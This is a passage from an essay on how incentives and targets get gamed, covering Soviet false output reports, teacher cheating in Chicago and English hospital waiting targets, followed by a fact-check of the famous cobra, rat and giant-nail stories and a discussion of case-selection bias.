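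Holmström and Milgrom also considered a worker who finds an hour of any task equally tiring. Any bonus for one task, however small, then draws all of the worker's effort to it. A flat salary can therefore be the best pay even when the employer can measure one of the tasks perfectly. This result depends on the worker doing a reasonable amount without a bonus, as the teacher did. Another solution is to put the measurable and unmeasurable tasks into separate jobs, so that a bonus for the measurable tasks doesn't draw effort away from the others.

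The teacher in this example never cheats, and her pupils really are better at arithmetic, as their scores show. An employer who finds that a bonus has done harm should therefore ask whether workers falsified the result or neglected other work. An audit will catch falsification, but it won't improve the pupils' writing.

### Soviet managers and invented output

Campbell's examples also included Soviet factories that supposedly made only their heaviest nails because planners counted output by weight. The archives of the Soviet courts and Communist Party contain much better evidence about Soviet targets. In *Forging Success*, Harrison (2009) used them to study *pripiski*, or "add-ons", which were fictional goods that managers included in their reports on the plan. Managers had a strong incentive to do this, because a director whose factory missed its monthly plan by a single percentage point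 lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of basic salary, and sometimes much more.

Harrison had two sets of cases. The first came from a crackdown on false reporting, which a secret decree ordered in July 1946. There were 160 trials by June 1947, and the justice ministries of the Soviet republics sent Moscow short summaries of 59 of them. The second set came from the party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members. It left fuller files on 101 cases from 1943 to 1962, and its investigators judged 88 of these proven.

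The frauds were large. Invented output averaged 25 per cent of the plan in the trials and 22 per cent in the party investigations, though only 10 of the trial cases and 29 of the party cases allow an estimate. The party cases cost the state an average of nearly 1.7 million rubles each, at a time when an ordinary public employee earned about 570 to 1,000 rubles a month. The managers and their colleagues gained much less than the state lost, mostly through unearned bonuses.

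A manager could rarely do this alone. If a factory claimed to have delivered goods that did not exist, its customer would notice, because the customer needed them to meet its own plan, so the customer had to collude. Local party leaders often had to collude too, since they would have looked bad if factories in their area had failed.

Tank factory no. 255, in the Urals city of Cheliabinsk, reported on 31 August 1943 that it had completed its August plan. It did not finish until 15 September, so 44 per cent of the September plan was still undone at the end of that month. The provincial party secretary knew, and told the director to catch up by 5 October. On 2 October the factory reported that it had fulfilled 100.3 per cent of the September plan, but it did not finish until 15 October. The false reporting probably came to light because the factory won third prize in a national competition and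 its workers, who knew the plan had not been met on time, started grumbling.

In the Ukrainian district of Ovruch, farms and the state purchasing office met their plans on paper with potatoes that were never delivered. In November 1960 district officials gave the farms receipts for 2,000 tons of potatoes to be delivered in the spring, and the purchasing office paid the farms 680,000 rubles. By spring there were no potatoes to deliver, and the agreement required the farms to buy back the missing potatoes at the retail price, for 1.4 million rubles. The farms lost 720,000 rubles, and workers in eastern Ukraine went without the potatoes.

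Managers who were caught usually received mild treatment. Four out of five party cases ended in reassignment to another post or something milder. Harrison explains that experienced managers were scarce, and that their superiors often shared the guilt and could not easily tell a manager who lied for personal gain from one who lied to keep production going.

Harrison also suggests that middle-sized conspiracies were more likely to stay hidden. A ring needed enough members to support one another's stories, but each new member was another possible informer. He found fewer middle-sized rings in the records than a standard statistical curve would predict, and inferred that the missing ones had escaped detection. That may be right, but it assumes that the true sizes followed the curve, which nobody can check.

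A Soviet campaign to increase meat production led officials to neglect future supply and falsify deliveries. In 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev set out to match American meat consumption, which meant raising national deliveries from 8 million to more than 20 million tons within a few years. The province of Riazan, near Moscow, promised very large increases. Farms produced some of the meat by slaughtering huge numbers of animals, including horses, but this used up the herds that would have supplied meat later. Officials invented the rest by counting the same deliveries repeatedly as they moved between provinces, and by counting deliveries that had not yet happened. The scandal broke in January 1961, and Riazan's party leader shot himself.

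Harrison concludes from this that if Riazan had cheated less, it would have had to slaughter more livestock, and consumers would eventually have suffered an even worse shortage. False reporting can therefore do less damage than meeting a target if the target is bad enough.

It is hard to tell how common such frauds were, because the archives contain only those that someone reported. Former Soviet officials who had emigrated told interviewers that small lies were routine and big ones rare. But the files are full of big ones, presumably because small ones seldom reached Moscow. Harrison infers that petty fraud was everywhere. But he doubts that fraud much distorted estimates of long-run Soviet growth, since steady exaggeration does not change a growth rate and managers who reported next month's output early had to make up the difference later. Figures for individual years could still be badly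 wrong.

Harrison also cites a survey that, unlike the Soviet files, covers honest firms as well as dishonest ones. In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers asked companies in more than 50 countries about fraud and executive pay, and 2,614 of them described how they paid senior executives. Of those with no performance-related pay, 6.6 per cent reported accounting fraud. The share was 10.5 per cent where performance-related pay made up as much as half of executives' pay, and 15.5 per cent where it made up more than half. Even in that last group, about 84 per cent reported no accounting fraud. Companies that pay for performance may also differ in other ways, so the pay may not be the whole cause.

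### Test scores in Chicago

From 1996, Chicago's public schools risked probation if their pupils scored low on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice test. Low-scoring pupils in certain grades could have to repeat the year. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for teachers who had responded by changing their pupils' answers.

Jacob and Levitt looked for classes that showed two signs of cheating by teachers. If a teacher has altered the answer sheets, the class's scores should jump that year and drop back the next, because the pupils never learned the material. The sheets should also contain unusual patterns, such as many pupils sharing an identical run of answers, or pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. They required both signs because either alone could be innocent. A gifted teacher can produce a jump in scores, and a confused one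 can teach a whole class the same mistake.

Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators took place in at least 4 to 5 per cent of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year. Cheating became more common when the incentives grew stronger. The true rate could be higher, because someone who changed only a few scattered answers would not have stood out.

*Catching Cheating Teachers* (2003) describes a test of the method in 2002, when school system officials retested more than a hundred classes under supervision. The method had flagged some of these classes, others had made large gains without suspicious answers, and others were chosen at random. Scores in the flagged classes fell sharply, while the other classes kept almost all of their gains. If the method had merely been picking out good teachers, the flagged classes would have kept their gains too.

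Cheating on this scale could explain little of a citywide rise in scores. If 5 per cent of classes cheated and each gained a whole extra school year, the city's average would rise by only a twentieth of a year. Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, found that Chicago's scores rose sharply relative to both their earlier trend and scores in other large Midwestern cities. But the same pupils made no comparable gains on Illinois's low-stakes state test.

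Jacob concluded that most of the improvement came from skills specific to the Iowa test and from pupils trying harder on it. Schools also placed more children in special education, held some back a year early, and shifted time away from science and social studies. None of this required altering answer sheets. The multitask model predicts the shift in teaching time.

Scores on two tests may differ because the tests cover different material. Daniel Koretz and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement*, got round this problem in an American school district that had replaced one test with another. Third-grade mathematics scores fell by about half a school year when the new test arrived, then recovered over the next few years. The researchers then gave pupils the old test and found that scores on it had fallen by about half a year. Pupils had apparently gained on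 the new test what they had lost on the old one, so much of the recovery must have come from familiarity with the new test.

High stakes have sometimes produced gains that carry over to tests without stakes. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 required every American state to judge schools by test results. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob, 2011) compared states that already had such systems with states that had to introduce them. It measured learning with a national survey test that has no consequences for schools, so teachers had little reason to prepare pupils for it. By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by 0.23 standard deviations, a substantial effect for a school reform. It had no detectable effect on fourth-grade reading.

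### Waiting for an English hospital

In the early 2000s the British government set England's public hospitals strict limits on how long patients could wait. It published star ratings for each hospital and made clear that managers who failed could lose their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, described this regime of "targets and terror" and collected evidence of how people had gamed it.

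Ambulance services had to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some services recorded many response times just under eight minutes and far fewer just over, and inspectors found that some services had "corrected" their figures. Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours, so some kept them waiting outside in ambulances until the staff were confident of meeting the deadline. In 2001 the National Audit Office reported that nine hospital trusts had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records.

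The worst harm that Bevan and Hood reported occurred at an eye hospital that met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. The harm did not involve false figures, so an auditor could have found all the hospital's waiting times accurate.

These cases prove that gaming happened and that it could seriously harm patients. But they cannot show whether waiting times fell overall, because a hospital can falsify some records and still treat most people sooner. *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper et al., 2008) compared England with Scotland, which had a very similar health service but did not adopt the English regime. For each country, it measured the change in the share of people on waiting lists who had waited more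 than six, nine or twelve months, then subtracted the Scottish change from the English one. If the share had fallen by 10 percentage points in England and 4 in Scotland, for example, the estimated effect of the targets would be a fall of 6 points.

Long waits fell further in England. Both published and unpublished figures showed that the targets had worked, though the size of the difference depended on which were used. The comparison assumes that nothing else caused waiting times in the two countries to diverge after 2001. A second study by the same researchers, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), also compared hospitals within England. It found no sign that hospitals had shifted work away from less closely monitored care, or that patients were in worse health when they left.

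This is consistent with the story of the eye hospital. National averages can hold steady while a few departments do serious damage, and the researchers could check only the kinds of care that were recorded. But their results do show that the improvement was not mostly imaginary, and that hospitals did not generally achieve it by neglecting other care enough to affect the figures.

A cluster of cases just inside a deadline can mean that staff treated people faster, moved them elsewhere or altered the records, and these have very different consequences for patients. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye, 2018) studied the unusually large number of patients who left emergency departments just before the four-hour limit. It estimated that the target shortened waits by 19 minutes for the patients it affected and reduced their mortality by 14 per cent, even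 though the cluster looked like a sign of gaming, much like the ambulance times just under eight minutes. Doctors also admitted more patients to hospital, which was expensive, and some of those admissions may have been made only to meet the target.

### Useful targets and ruined ones

Rewarding the target changed what people did in all three places, but the overall effects differed. English patients waited less, Chicago's pupils improved mainly on the test that counted, and the Soviet meat campaign depleted the herds it depended on. Complete proxy failure, in which the number keeps rising but gives no information about the goal, is rare even in these records; the potato receipts at Ovruch come closest.

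Part of the difference lies in what people could most easily do under pressure. A hospital that wanted shorter waits could often get them by treating patients sooner, which was what the government wanted. No farm could double its meat deliveries in a year by honest means. Soviet authorities also punished a shortfall of 1 per cent almost as severely as a large one, so a manager who was slightly behind had about as much reason to lie as one who was far behind.

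Independent checks also matter. Officials supervised the retests in Chicago, and the national survey test had no consequences for schools, so researchers could use both to tell real learning from the appearance of it. Soviet planners, by contrast, relied heavily on local officials whose reputations depended on the figures. In Cheliabinsk, the complaints about the false report came from workers, apparently only after it had won the factory a prize.

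## Are the best-known stories true?

Historians and economists learned about Soviet meat, Chicago test scores and English hospitals from archives and statistics. But people warning about bad incentives more often tell one of a few short stories, about cobras in Delhi, rats in Hanoi or a giant nail in the Soviet Union. Writers on environmental collapse cite Easter Island, and economists cite lighthouses, bees and keyboards. Researchers have now checked most of these stories, with mixed results.

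### Cobras in Delhi

In the usual version, British officials in colonial Delhi offered a reward for dead cobras, and residents began breeding cobras to collect it. When the officials found out, they cancelled the reward. The breeders then released their worthless snakes, and Delhi ended up with more cobras than before. The German economist Horst Siebert named the "cobra effect" after this story in his 2001 book *Der Kobra-Effekt*.

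*How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, by the Indian snake-rescue organisation Friends of Snakes Society, draws on newspapers from 1868 to 1894, government proceedings and a natural history journal. The Society found no contemporary documentation of a cobra-breeding operation and no record of anyone being prosecuted for one.

The bounties themselves were real. In 1872 the government of Madras, in southern India, offered two annas (threepence) for every venomous snake. People handed in 74 snakes that March and 425,057 the following March, and over the year the government paid £15,728 for more than 1.25 million. A survey published in 1878 listed a reward of two annas a snake in Punjab, the province that then included Delhi, so Delhi probably had a bounty too.

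The rumour of breeding is also much older than Siebert's book, and by the early twentieth century some people treated it as common knowledge. Mark Twain joked in his autobiography that the best way to increase the number of snakes in India was to pay a bounty on them. Hansard (1907), the record of the British Parliament, reports that an MP named Rees asked the government to consider ending the rewards because they encouraged snake charmers to breed poisonous snakes. The minister replied that the rewards cost only about £200 a year across all of India, and did not comment on the breeding.

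Thirty years earlier, officials had only predicted breeding. In 1877 the government of Bombay declined to raise its rewards because this would "put a premium on breeding" snakes, but it cited no case of anyone doing so. In 1876 a Yorkshire newspaper repeated an insinuation that Indians had reared nine-tenths of the cobras killed in Bengal, which would have meant more than 74,000 snakes. The earliest report the Society found appeared in a London newspaper in September 1873. It mentioned an allegation that people were breeding cobras, but cast doubt on it in the same sentence because the province had so much scrubland that the supply of wild snakes seemed unlimited.

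Edward Nicholson, an official who did handle the snakes, tried out a bounty at Bangalore in 1873. The British Library's *Destruction of Venomous Snakes in India* (2012) quotes his report. At eight annas a cobra, villagers brought him as many as 20 at a time, and when he cut the rate to three annas they brought far fewer. He warned that a high enough reward would make people fetch cobras from distant places and keep them alive until they could sell them, but he did not report that either had happened.

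In 1887 the Bombay government asked the local natural history society whether the rumours of snake-breeding were likely to be true. Its secretary, H. M. Phipson, replied in a letter excerpted in *Snake-Breeding for the Government Reward* (1887). He thought breeding "highly improbable", since as far as he knew cobras had never bred in captivity. He suspected the rumours came from forest people who collected snakes' eggs and kept them until they hatched, to claim the reward if the young were venomous. Some people might also have kept pregnant vipers until they gave birth. A viper-catcher who waits exploits the scheme by collecting a reward for every young snake as well as the mother, but this doesn't add to the number of snakes in the wild because they are all killed.

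Phipson's letter is weaker evidence than the Friends of Snakes Society claims. The Society calls it an expert investigation, but Phipson was giving an opinion, and the journal's note ended with the remark that district officers often mentioned the rumours and that "the sooner the truth is ascertained the better". The Society also relies on Sir Joseph Fayrer, a leading authority on snakebite, who wrote in 1891 that venomous snakes grew too slowly for anyone to breed them at a profit. The Society considers him especially credible because he supported the bounties, but his support seems to make him less credible, since it gave him a motive to dismiss the main objection to them.

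Even so, breeding cannot explain the numbers in Madras. If a captive snake produced 20 young a year, breeders would have needed more than 21,000 laying females to supply the catch of March 1873 alone. The Madras government did halve the bounty that May and restrict it to cobras, but the Society gives a simpler reason: the scheme had become very expensive.

The Society cannot show that nobody ever bred cobras, because a family that kept a few might well have left no trace in the records. But a trade large enough to alarm a city government and then refill the streets with snakes should have left some trace. The story is an example of the cobra effect only if the breeders released their snakes, and that is its least supported part. None of the nineteenth-century documents that the Society quotes mentions such a release.

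### Rats in Hanoi

The Hanoi story is much better sourced. In the mid-1990s the American historian Michael Vann, working in the French colonial archives at Aix-en-Provence, ordered a file because of its odd title, "Destruction of Animals in the City". He told Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, an interview about his book of the same name, that it contained about a hundred identical forms recording how many rats had been killed in two districts of Hanoi from April to July 1902. The daily total began in the hundreds, often reached between 7,000 and 14,000, and once passed 20,000. It then dwindled to zero, and nothing in the file explained why.

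Vann pieced the rest together from memoirs, medical records and other files in France and Vietnam. Brown rats had colonised the new sewers under Hanoi's French Quarter, and health officials feared they would bring plague. The sewer workers went on strike rather than hunt them, and the city offered the public a few cents a rat. Vann explained in *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert, 2018) that officials asked for only the tails because they did not want thousands of dead rats at city hall. After about three months, they learned that live, tailless rats were running around outside the city. They then discovered rat farms in nearby villages and a black market that brought rats to Hanoi from all over northern Vietnam.

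The daily forms are the strongest evidence in this account. They prove that officials recorded enormous numbers of kills, but on days when they were actually counting tails, they could not have known how many rats had died. The forms also do not show where the rats came from. For the farms and the smuggling, Vann relied on other sources, which he describes only in general terms in the interviews, and he gives no figures for the number of farms or the rats they raised. Much of this evidence presumably comes from French officials, who may have been as ready to suspect their colonial subjects as the British were. However, the French reported finding farms, whereas the government of Bombay only predicted them.

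Farming probably supplied a small part of the total. A brown rat is pregnant for about three weeks and her young take two or three months to mature, so anyone who started a farm in April had time for only a few litters by July. Smuggling paid immediately, and so did cutting off a rat's tail and letting it go. Hunters could do the latter because the bounty was for tails, and a rat can keep breeding without its tail, whereas a cobra has to be killed for its skin.

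Vann's research supports the claim that people farmed animals for a bounty, but it does not show that Hanoi ended up with more rats than it started with, because nobody counted the live rats.

### The giant nail

In 1954 the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil* printed a cartoon of a factory whose entire output was one giant nail, hanging from cranes. A worker asks who needs such a nail. The manager replies that this doesn't matter, because the nail fulfils the factory's whole plan. The joke depends on readers knowing that planners often measured output by weight.

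Three years later, *Newsweek* described a nail factory in a city on the Volga. Its manager supposedly made only small nails when his target was a number, and only large ones when it was a weight. The magazine may have been reporting on a real factory or repeating a joke to which someone had added a location. Either way, a factory that makes too many large nails is much less absurd than one that makes a single nail the size of a lorry.

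Many later writers repeat the nail story without mentioning the cartoon. The economist James Miller, in a 2026 catalogue of historical precedents for AI disasters, states as fact that Soviet factories met their targets by making a few huge, unusable nails. Other examples make the same point without relying on a cartoon. Nikita Khrushchev complained in 1959 that Soviet factories were making the heaviest chandeliers they could because planners measured their output in tons. A maker of chemical equipment kept its old designs because the better ones weighed less. Harrison's court and party files, with their fictitious tanks and potatoes, are harder to illustrate but are better evidence still.

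### Easter Island

Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, is the standard example of a society that destroyed itself by using up its resources. In *Collapse* (2005), the geographer Jared Diamond wrote that the islanders felled their forest, partly to move their giant statues, and then starved, fought and died in large numbers before Europeans arrived in 1722. He wondered what the person who cut down the last palm was thinking.

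Easter Island's forest did disappear, but archaeologists still disagree about how much of the damage people did directly. Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo, in *The Statues That Walked* (2011), blame much of it on rats that came with the first settlers and ate the palm nuts, which kept the forest from growing back. If they are right, there may never have been a decision to cut down the last palm, which is what puzzled Diamond.

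The evidence for a population crash is much weaker. A crash requires a large earlier population, and some researchers had estimated that the island once held 17,500 people or more, compared with about 3,000 when Europeans arrived. Dylan Davis and colleagues used satellite images to map the rock gardens where islanders grew sweet potatoes (*Island-Wide Characterization of Agricultural Production Challenges the Demographic Collapse Hypothesis for Rapa Nui*, 2024). They found only 0.76 square kilometres of them, less than a fifth of the lowest earlier estimate, and concluded that the island could probably never have fed that many people.

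DNA offers an independent check on whether the population collapsed. When a population shrinks to a few survivors, their descendants share unusually long stretches of identical DNA. J. Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui Genomes Reveal Resilience and Pre-European Contact with the Americas*, looked for this pattern in the genomes of 15 islanders who lived between about 1670 and 1950. They found no sign of a severe crash in the 1600s, though a milder decline might not show up in so small a sample.

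The island's best-documented catastrophe came in the 1860s. Raiders from Peru carried off about 1,500 people as forced labourers, epidemics followed, and by 1877 only about 110 islanders were left. Losing the forest had surely harmed the islanders too, since they could not build large canoes without large trees. But it is hard to call the deforestation a tragedy of the commons, because nobody knows what rules the islanders had about felling trees or how well they followed them.

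### Lighthouses, bees and keyboards

Economists used some of their best-known examples long before anyone checked them. From John Stuart Mill onwards, many cited the lighthouse to show that governments must provide some services. They argued that no private owner could make a living from one, because ships benefit from the light whether or not they pay. In *The Lighthouse in Economics*, Ronald Coase (1974) found that private owners in England had built and run lighthouses for centuries, collecting tolls from ships in port. In 1820 they still ran 22 of the 46 lighthouses in England and Wales.

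Coase's history refutes the claim that nobody could charge for a lighthouse, but it does not show that a free market could provide one without the state's help. As Élodie Bertrand (2006) pointed out in *The Coasean Analysis of Lighthouse Financing*, the owners got their rights from the Crown, which also required ships to pay. Paul Samuelson, whose textbook was one of Coase's targets, also made an argument that historical records cannot settle. One more passing ship adds nothing to the cost of the light, so a toll that keeps any ship away is wasteful even if it is easy to collect.

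The story of the bees comes from a 1952 article by the economist James Meade, who imagined an apple grower whose blossom feeds a neighbour's bees. The grower receives nothing for the honey and so plants too few trees. Steven Cheung's *The Fable of the Bees* (1973) found that growers and beekeepers in Washington State had long been paying one another. Growers hired hives to pollinate crops that yielded little honey, and beekeepers paid for access to crops that yielded a lot. Bees also wander into neighbouring orchards, but by local custom each grower hired about as many hives as the neighbours did.

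Meade could have replied that his orchard was hypothetical. Contracts in one American state do not show that growers and beekeepers make them everywhere, and nobody can sign a contract for wild bees. Cheung showed that Meade's example was badly chosen, but the theory that people produce too little of something when others benefit from it without paying still holds wherever payment is too difficult to arrange.

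The keyboard dispute is about coordination. Paul David argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) that typists were stuck with an inferior layout. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought the machines because typists knew the layout. This resembles Skyrms's stag hunt, since everyone might gain by switching together but nobody gains by switching alone. As evidence of a better layout, David cited US Navy experiments in which typists retrained on August Dvorak's rival keyboard and recovered the cost of retraining within ten days.

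Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1990) re-examined those experiments in *The Fable of the Keys* and found them badly designed. They also noted that Dvorak, then a naval officer, may have helped run them. A 1956 government study had very different results. Its ten retrained typists needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, just to regain their old speeds, and then improved less with practice than typists who had stayed with QWERTY. Dvorak's supporters have accused the study's author of prejudice against the layout.

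David later replied that his real subject was how small early events can settle which standard wins, and that this did not depend on how much better Dvorak's keyboard was. With that reply he keeps his point about history but loses his example of a failure. If the two layouts are about equally good, typists have no reason to wish they could all switch, and the popularity of QWERTY is not a coordination failure.

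### When a story turns out to be false

A claim that something can happen loses its support if its only example turns out to be false, but another example can often replace it. Rats in Hanoi can replace cobras in Delhi as evidence that people will farm pests for a bounty. A theory isn't refuted when a story used to illustrate it turns out to be false. Holmström and Milgrom's model of teachers' incentives, for example, doesn't depend on the story of the Soviet nail factory.

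Claims about how often incentives backfire are affected more. Someone who has heard a dozen stories of backfiring bounties may conclude that bounties usually backfire, but the number of stories depends partly on how entertaining they are. Suppose a story has a 60 per cent chance of becoming famous if it is true and a 50 per cent chance if it is false. A listener who thought the story 50 per cent likely to be true should raise that only to about 55 per cent on learning that it is famous. Ten retellings that all go back to Siebert provide no more evidence than one.

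A writer who presents the giant nail as a real event has probably not looked for its source, and may not have checked the other examples on the same list either. Those examples could all be true, but the reader now has to check them. This matters most when an argument rests on the number of its precedents, because readers don't have time to check each one and must take them on trust.

Even a short popular article can handle these stories carefully. The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) tells the cobra story as a wonderful tale, says that its author has seen no evidence that it happened, and then turns to Vann's research on a bounty that did go wrong.

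### Why neat stories spread

Retelling tends to remove whatever makes a story awkward. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett had English students read an unfamiliar Native American tale and retell it from memory (*Remembering*, 1932). Their versions grew shorter and more conventional, and puzzling details disappeared or turned into familiar ones. Stories also spread more easily when they provoke strong feelings. In *Emotional Selection in Memes* (2001), Chip Heath, Chris Bell and Emily Sternberg found that people were more willing to pass on an urban legend when it was more disgusting.

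The cobra story has changed much as Bartlett's experiments would predict. Phrases such as "it was alleged" have dropped out, and the setting has moved from Madras, Bangalore and Bombay to Delhi, the later capital of British India. The story has also gained details that no known record supports. In The Dish's *When A Bounty Produces A Bounty* (2012), a finance professor attributes the bounty to "the British governor, or whoever" and says people handed in cobra skins. Lucas and Fuller's *Bounties, Grants, and Market-Making Entrepreneurship* (2018) calls the story an anecdote and says people handed in tails. Consequences' *Delhi's British government paid for dead cobras to cut…* adds breeding pairs in pits and says that contemporary accounts record no strong warnings from inside the government before the scheme began. But Nicholson had given such a warning in 1873, after his trial at Bangalore.

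These stories are also useful to the people who tell them, such as economics lecturers, because each takes under a minute and ends with officials looking foolish. Le Breton (2024), in *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze*, suggests that the cobra story's popularity is evidence about which stories people choose to believe. The Friends of Snakes Society argues more bluntly that the story caricatures Indians as cunning opportunists. That caricature may help explain why British newspapers printed the rumour in the 1870s, but it explains less about the giant nail story, which Soviet satirists invented to mock their own country's factories.

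True stories spread through the same channels as false ones. Vann published an article on the rats in 2003 and assumed a few dozen colleagues had read it. In 2012 the producers of the *Freakonomics* podcast called him because his research illustrated "perverse incentives", a term he had never heard, and economists and business journalists began to cite him. The same podcast also broadcast the finance professor's account of the cobras. Vann's story came from an archive and the professor's from hearsay, but listeners could not have known that from the stories alone.

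### How to check a story

Most of the errors described here would have come to light under a fairly simple procedure:

1. Divide the story into separate claims. "Delhi had a bounty", "people bred cobras" and "the number of cobras rose" need different evidence.
2. Follow the citations back to the earliest account, and note which details appear only in later ones.
3. Ask how the earliest author could have known. Officials who find a rat farm are better witnesses than officials who expect one.
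4. Work out what records the event should have left, such as payments, prosecutions or complaints, and whether anyone has looked for them.
5. Read the best reply to the debunker as well, since debunkers also like a neat story.
6. Restate the lesson using only the claims that survive, and see whether it still supports the argument.

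## How does the choice of cases shape the conclusion?

A list of failures can mislead even if every story on it is true, because a researcher who chooses cases because they failed cannot compare them with successes. This problem is called *selection on the outcome*. For example, a study of failed commons may find that most of them had no inspectors, but the same may be true of most commons that did well.

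### Fifty failed commons

Suppose a researcher collects the records of 50 failed commons and finds that nobody enforced the rules in 40 of them. How strongly this suggests that weak enforcement ruins commons depends on how often the rules also went unenforced in commons that survived.

| | Without enforcement | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Failed commons in her collection | 40 | 10 |
| Failure rate if the region had 100 of each kind | 40% | 10% |
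| Failure rate if it had 800 without and 50 with | 5% | 20% |

A collection of failures alone cannot show whether commons without enforcement fail more often than commons with it. Suppose a researcher collects all 50 failed commons from a region, and 40 of them had no enforcement. If the region had 100 commons of each kind, those without enforcement failed four times as often as the others (40% against 10%). If it had 800 without enforcement and 50 with it, those without enforcement failed a quarter as often (5% against 20%), and they make up most of her collection only because most commons in the region had no enforcement.

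She could find out which was true from a random sample of 50 surviving commons, without surveying the whole region. If the region had 100 commons without enforcement and 100 with it, about 20 of the 50 survivors would lack enforcement, compared with 40 of the 50 failures. If it had 800 without and 50 with, 47 or 48 of the survivors would lack it, which is more than among the failures. Medical researchers use the same method when they compare patients with a rare disease to healthy people.

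Even a complete count would not show whether enforcement helps prevent failure. Villages may appoint inspectors because their pasture is already in trouble, in which case enforcement would be correlated with failure even if it helped.

### Growth, revolution and inflation

The classic statement of the problem is *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), by the political scientist Barbara Geddes. In her first example, scholars had noticed that Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew quickly while their governments kept trade unions weak, and many concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow.

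Geddes scored a much larger group of developing countries from 1 to 4 on how far they repressed labour, and compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for only 7 per cent of the variation in growth, and countries that repressed labour more grew slightly more slowly, if anything. She did not claim to have disproved the theory, since a fuller analysis might have found an effect her simple comparison missed. But the pattern that had persuaded people disappeared once she included slow-growing countries.

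When Geddes looked only at East Asia, repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation. East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2 per cent a year over the period, against 1.0 per cent in Africa, so a specialist who chose these countries for their region would get much the same effect as if they had chosen them for their growth.

Geddes also re-examined *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), in which Theda Skocpol explained the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions. Skocpol argued that pressure from foreign powers had contributed to virtually all revolutionary crises. She compared these revolutions with countries that had avoided revolution, such as Japan and Prussia, but Geddes objected that none of the comparisons tested her claim about foreign pressure.

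Geddes tested Skocpol's theory on nine Latin American countries that had the kinds of villages and landowners it required. These countries had suffered eight military defeats that involved an invasion or a loss of territory. Only one led to a revolution within 20 years, in Bolivia, which lost a war in 1935 and had a revolution in 1952. Mexico had a revolution in 1910 and Nicaragua had one in 1979, both without any such defeat.

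Geddes thought these results cast doubt on Skocpol's argument. They do refute the idea that defeat usually leads to revolution, but she did not count the peaceful periods without a revolution. Nine countries with about 150 years of independence each have had roughly 67 twenty-year periods in total. A revolution occurred in one of the eight periods that followed a defeat (12.5 per cent) and in two of the other 59 or so (about 3 per cent). On that rough count, revolution was more likely after a defeat, but Bolivia is the only case of this, which is far too little evidence to rely on.

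The year in which a study ends can also affect its conclusion. Geddes's example is the economist Albert Hirschman's study of inflation in Chile, which ended in 1961. Inflation had just fallen from 33 per cent in 1959 to 5 per cent, then risen to 10, and Hirschman expected the groups competing for income to learn that pushing up prices was futile. Nothing in the figures for the next decade suggests that they learned this. A historian who ends the story of a fishery in the year it collapsed could make a similar mistake by missing a later recovery.

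### What a collection of failures can still do

A collection of failures can still support some conclusions. One well-documented case is enough to show that a type of failure can happen, and several can test whether a condition is *necessary*, meaning that failure never happens without it. Of the 50 failed commons, 10 failed despite enforcement, which refutes the claim that commons fail only when nobody enforces the rules, however many other commons succeeded.

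The political scientist Douglas Dion made this defence in *Evidence and Inference in the Comparative Case Study* (1998). The defence also weakens part of Geddes's case against Skocpol. If the claim is that revolutions need foreign pressure, seven defeats without a revolution don't count against it. The revolutions in Mexico and Nicaragua could count against it, but Geddes allowed that both countries might have faced some lesser pressure that her strict test missed.

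A condition can be present in every failure without explaining why any of them happened. Every overgrazed common had grass and animals, for example, but so did every healthy one. A researcher has to study successes as well as failures to find out whether a necessary condition helps distinguish between them.

Studying failures can also help explain why they differ from one another. David Collier and James Mahoney, in *Insights and Pitfalls* (1996), noticed that arguments about selection bias sometimes stalled because people disagreed about what outcome a study was meant to explain. The 50 failed commons are a biased sample for studying why commons fail, but a good one for studying why some ruined pastures recovered within ten years and others never did. Geddes herself thought that studies of chosen cases were ideal for working out in detail how something happens.

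Geddes recommended choosing cases at random where possible, but a random sample can miss a rare outcome. Ten countries drawn at random from ten random years would probably include no revolutions. Plümper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) used computer simulations to compare ways of choosing cases, and found that some led to correct conclusions about causes much more reliably than others.

### Records that only survivors leave

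Old records often have the opposite bias, and the evidence from Ostrom's oldest commons may have it too. Suppose 300 villages appointed pasture inspectors in 1400, and only 30 of them still had a usable common in 1700. If the other 270 left no records, a historian will find 30 inspected commons that lasted three centuries and none that failed. Inspection will seem to explain why the commons lasted, although nine out of ten villages that tried it lost theirs.

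Recent failures tend to leave more records than recent successes. A disaster leads to inquiries, trials and newspaper stories, while little is written about a fishery that has a decent year. Someone who compares long-lived medieval institutions with modern scandals could easily conclude that people have become worse at managing things together, even if the only change is in which cases left records.

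Prevented failures are the hardest to count. If a minister closes a fishing ground in time, the fish survive and the closure may look unnecessary. Other solutions, such as standard weights and measures, become so ordinary that people forget the problem they solved. A catalogue limited to harms, like James Miller's list of precedents for AI disasters, leaves out all of these cases by design.

### Eleven thousand fisheries

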